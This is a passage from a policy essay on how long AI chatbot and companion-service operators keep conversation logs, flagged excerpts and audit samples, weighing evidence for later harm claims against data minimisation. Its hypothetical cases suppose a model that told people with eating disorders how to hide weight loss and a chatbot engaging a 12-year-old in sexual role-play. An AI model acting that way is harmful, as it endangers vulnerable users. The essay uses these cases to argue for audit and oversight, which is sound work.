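Suppose an operator withdraws a model after six months of use. A year later, researchers discover that it told people with eating disorders how to hide their weight loss. By then, the operator has long since deleted both the flagged excerpts and the unflagged transcripts.

The audit sample still contains all 18,000 conversations from those six months, the oldest of them 18 months old. If the fault affected one conversation in a thousand, the sample should include about 18 examples. At one in 100,000, there is only about a 16% chance that it includes any. The operator can also rerun the old model with simulated users if it has kept a copy. It should keep one, along with the test results. The AI Act similarly requires makers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years but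 event logs for as little as six months.

The operator can't identify everyone who received the advice. It could publish a warning and offer users a tool that searches their own chat histories for the advice, but the tool would help only people who kept their chats. A full archive would let the operator reach more of those affected, but it would have had to keep about 1.8 billion conversations from that model for a year after the model's withdrawal, nearly all of them irrelevant to the fault.

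### A child's account

A 12-year-old joins an adult companion service with a false birth date, and the operator works out her age four months later. Under Replika's policy, Luka would promptly block her access and delete her account. Prompt deletion seems to follow from data minimisation, but it would also destroy the evidence if the chatbot had engaged her in sexual role-play. Character.AI, by contrast, kept minors' chats after it stopped them from having open-ended conversations.

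The operator should close the account and run its detectors over the stored history before deleting any of that history. Anything the detectors flag goes into the 44-day review, and the operator can delete the rest within a week. The operator should leave children's conversations out of the random sample, because the benefit of including any one child is small and children who volunteer with their parents' agreement can help fill the gap.

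If she has seriously harmed herself and California's law for children applies, the operator must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The statute overrides the 44-day limit only for those records. The operator should store them separately, since it is keeping them to establish what happened to her.

In California, the time limit for a child's own injury claim generally starts to run when she turns 18, so the reasoning that gave two years for an adult would mean keeping her text-free record of flags for about eight. That is a long time to keep a note that a child was in distress. An independent custodian could hold the record and release it only to her, her legal representative or a court.

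### Do short periods destroy evidence?

Retention limits destroy some evidence. Suppose a man deletes his chats and dies, and his sister learns about the chatbot three months later. Under the schedule, she could establish that the software had flagged him on certain dates and what the company did about it, but not what the chatbot wrote. Those missing messages might decide a lawsuit.

Keeping unflagged text for 90 days would help her, but operators would then hold about 900 million conversations at any time instead of 70 million. That might still be justified if many families were in her position, and operators should publish how often late complaints fail because there is no transcript. Until they do, letting users choose is a better remedy. An adult could ask the operator to keep an encrypted copy of their chats that only a person they name can open after they die. People who deleted their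 chats to hide them would probably not choose this.

The objection is stronger when it is about incentives. A careless operator's reviewers could clear every flag within minutes, leaving no text to check. A second reviewer should therefore reread a random sample of cleared excerpts before the operator deletes them, and an outside auditor should be able to choose part of that sample. Courts could also treat deletion outside the published schedule as a sign that the missing text would have hurt the operator. Operators would then gain little by deleting early and would not need to keep everything to look honest.

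### Is any fixed period arbitrary?

The exact limit is somewhat arbitrary. Nobody can show that flagged excerpts should be kept for 44 days rather than 40, but the range is much less arbitrary. Doubling both the review and contest times gives 88 days, which is still far short of the two or three years that Anthropic and Google allow themselves. A companion operator that wanted two years would have to explain which step takes that long.

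Under a policy of keeping logs "as long as necessary", someone at the company still has to decide when to delete them, or the data will accumulate. A published limit at least gives a regulator or a user a specific number to dispute. If an operator finds that 99% of its reviews finish within five days, it can no longer justify a 14-day limit.

A fixed period could be too short for an unusual case, such as an investigation that involves hundreds of users. The operator can allow extensions if a named person approves each one, records the reason and sets a new end date. It should also shorten a period when the reason for it no longer applies. A small service with nobody to review flagged conversations can't justify keeping them for review, so it should use only live checks until it hires someone.
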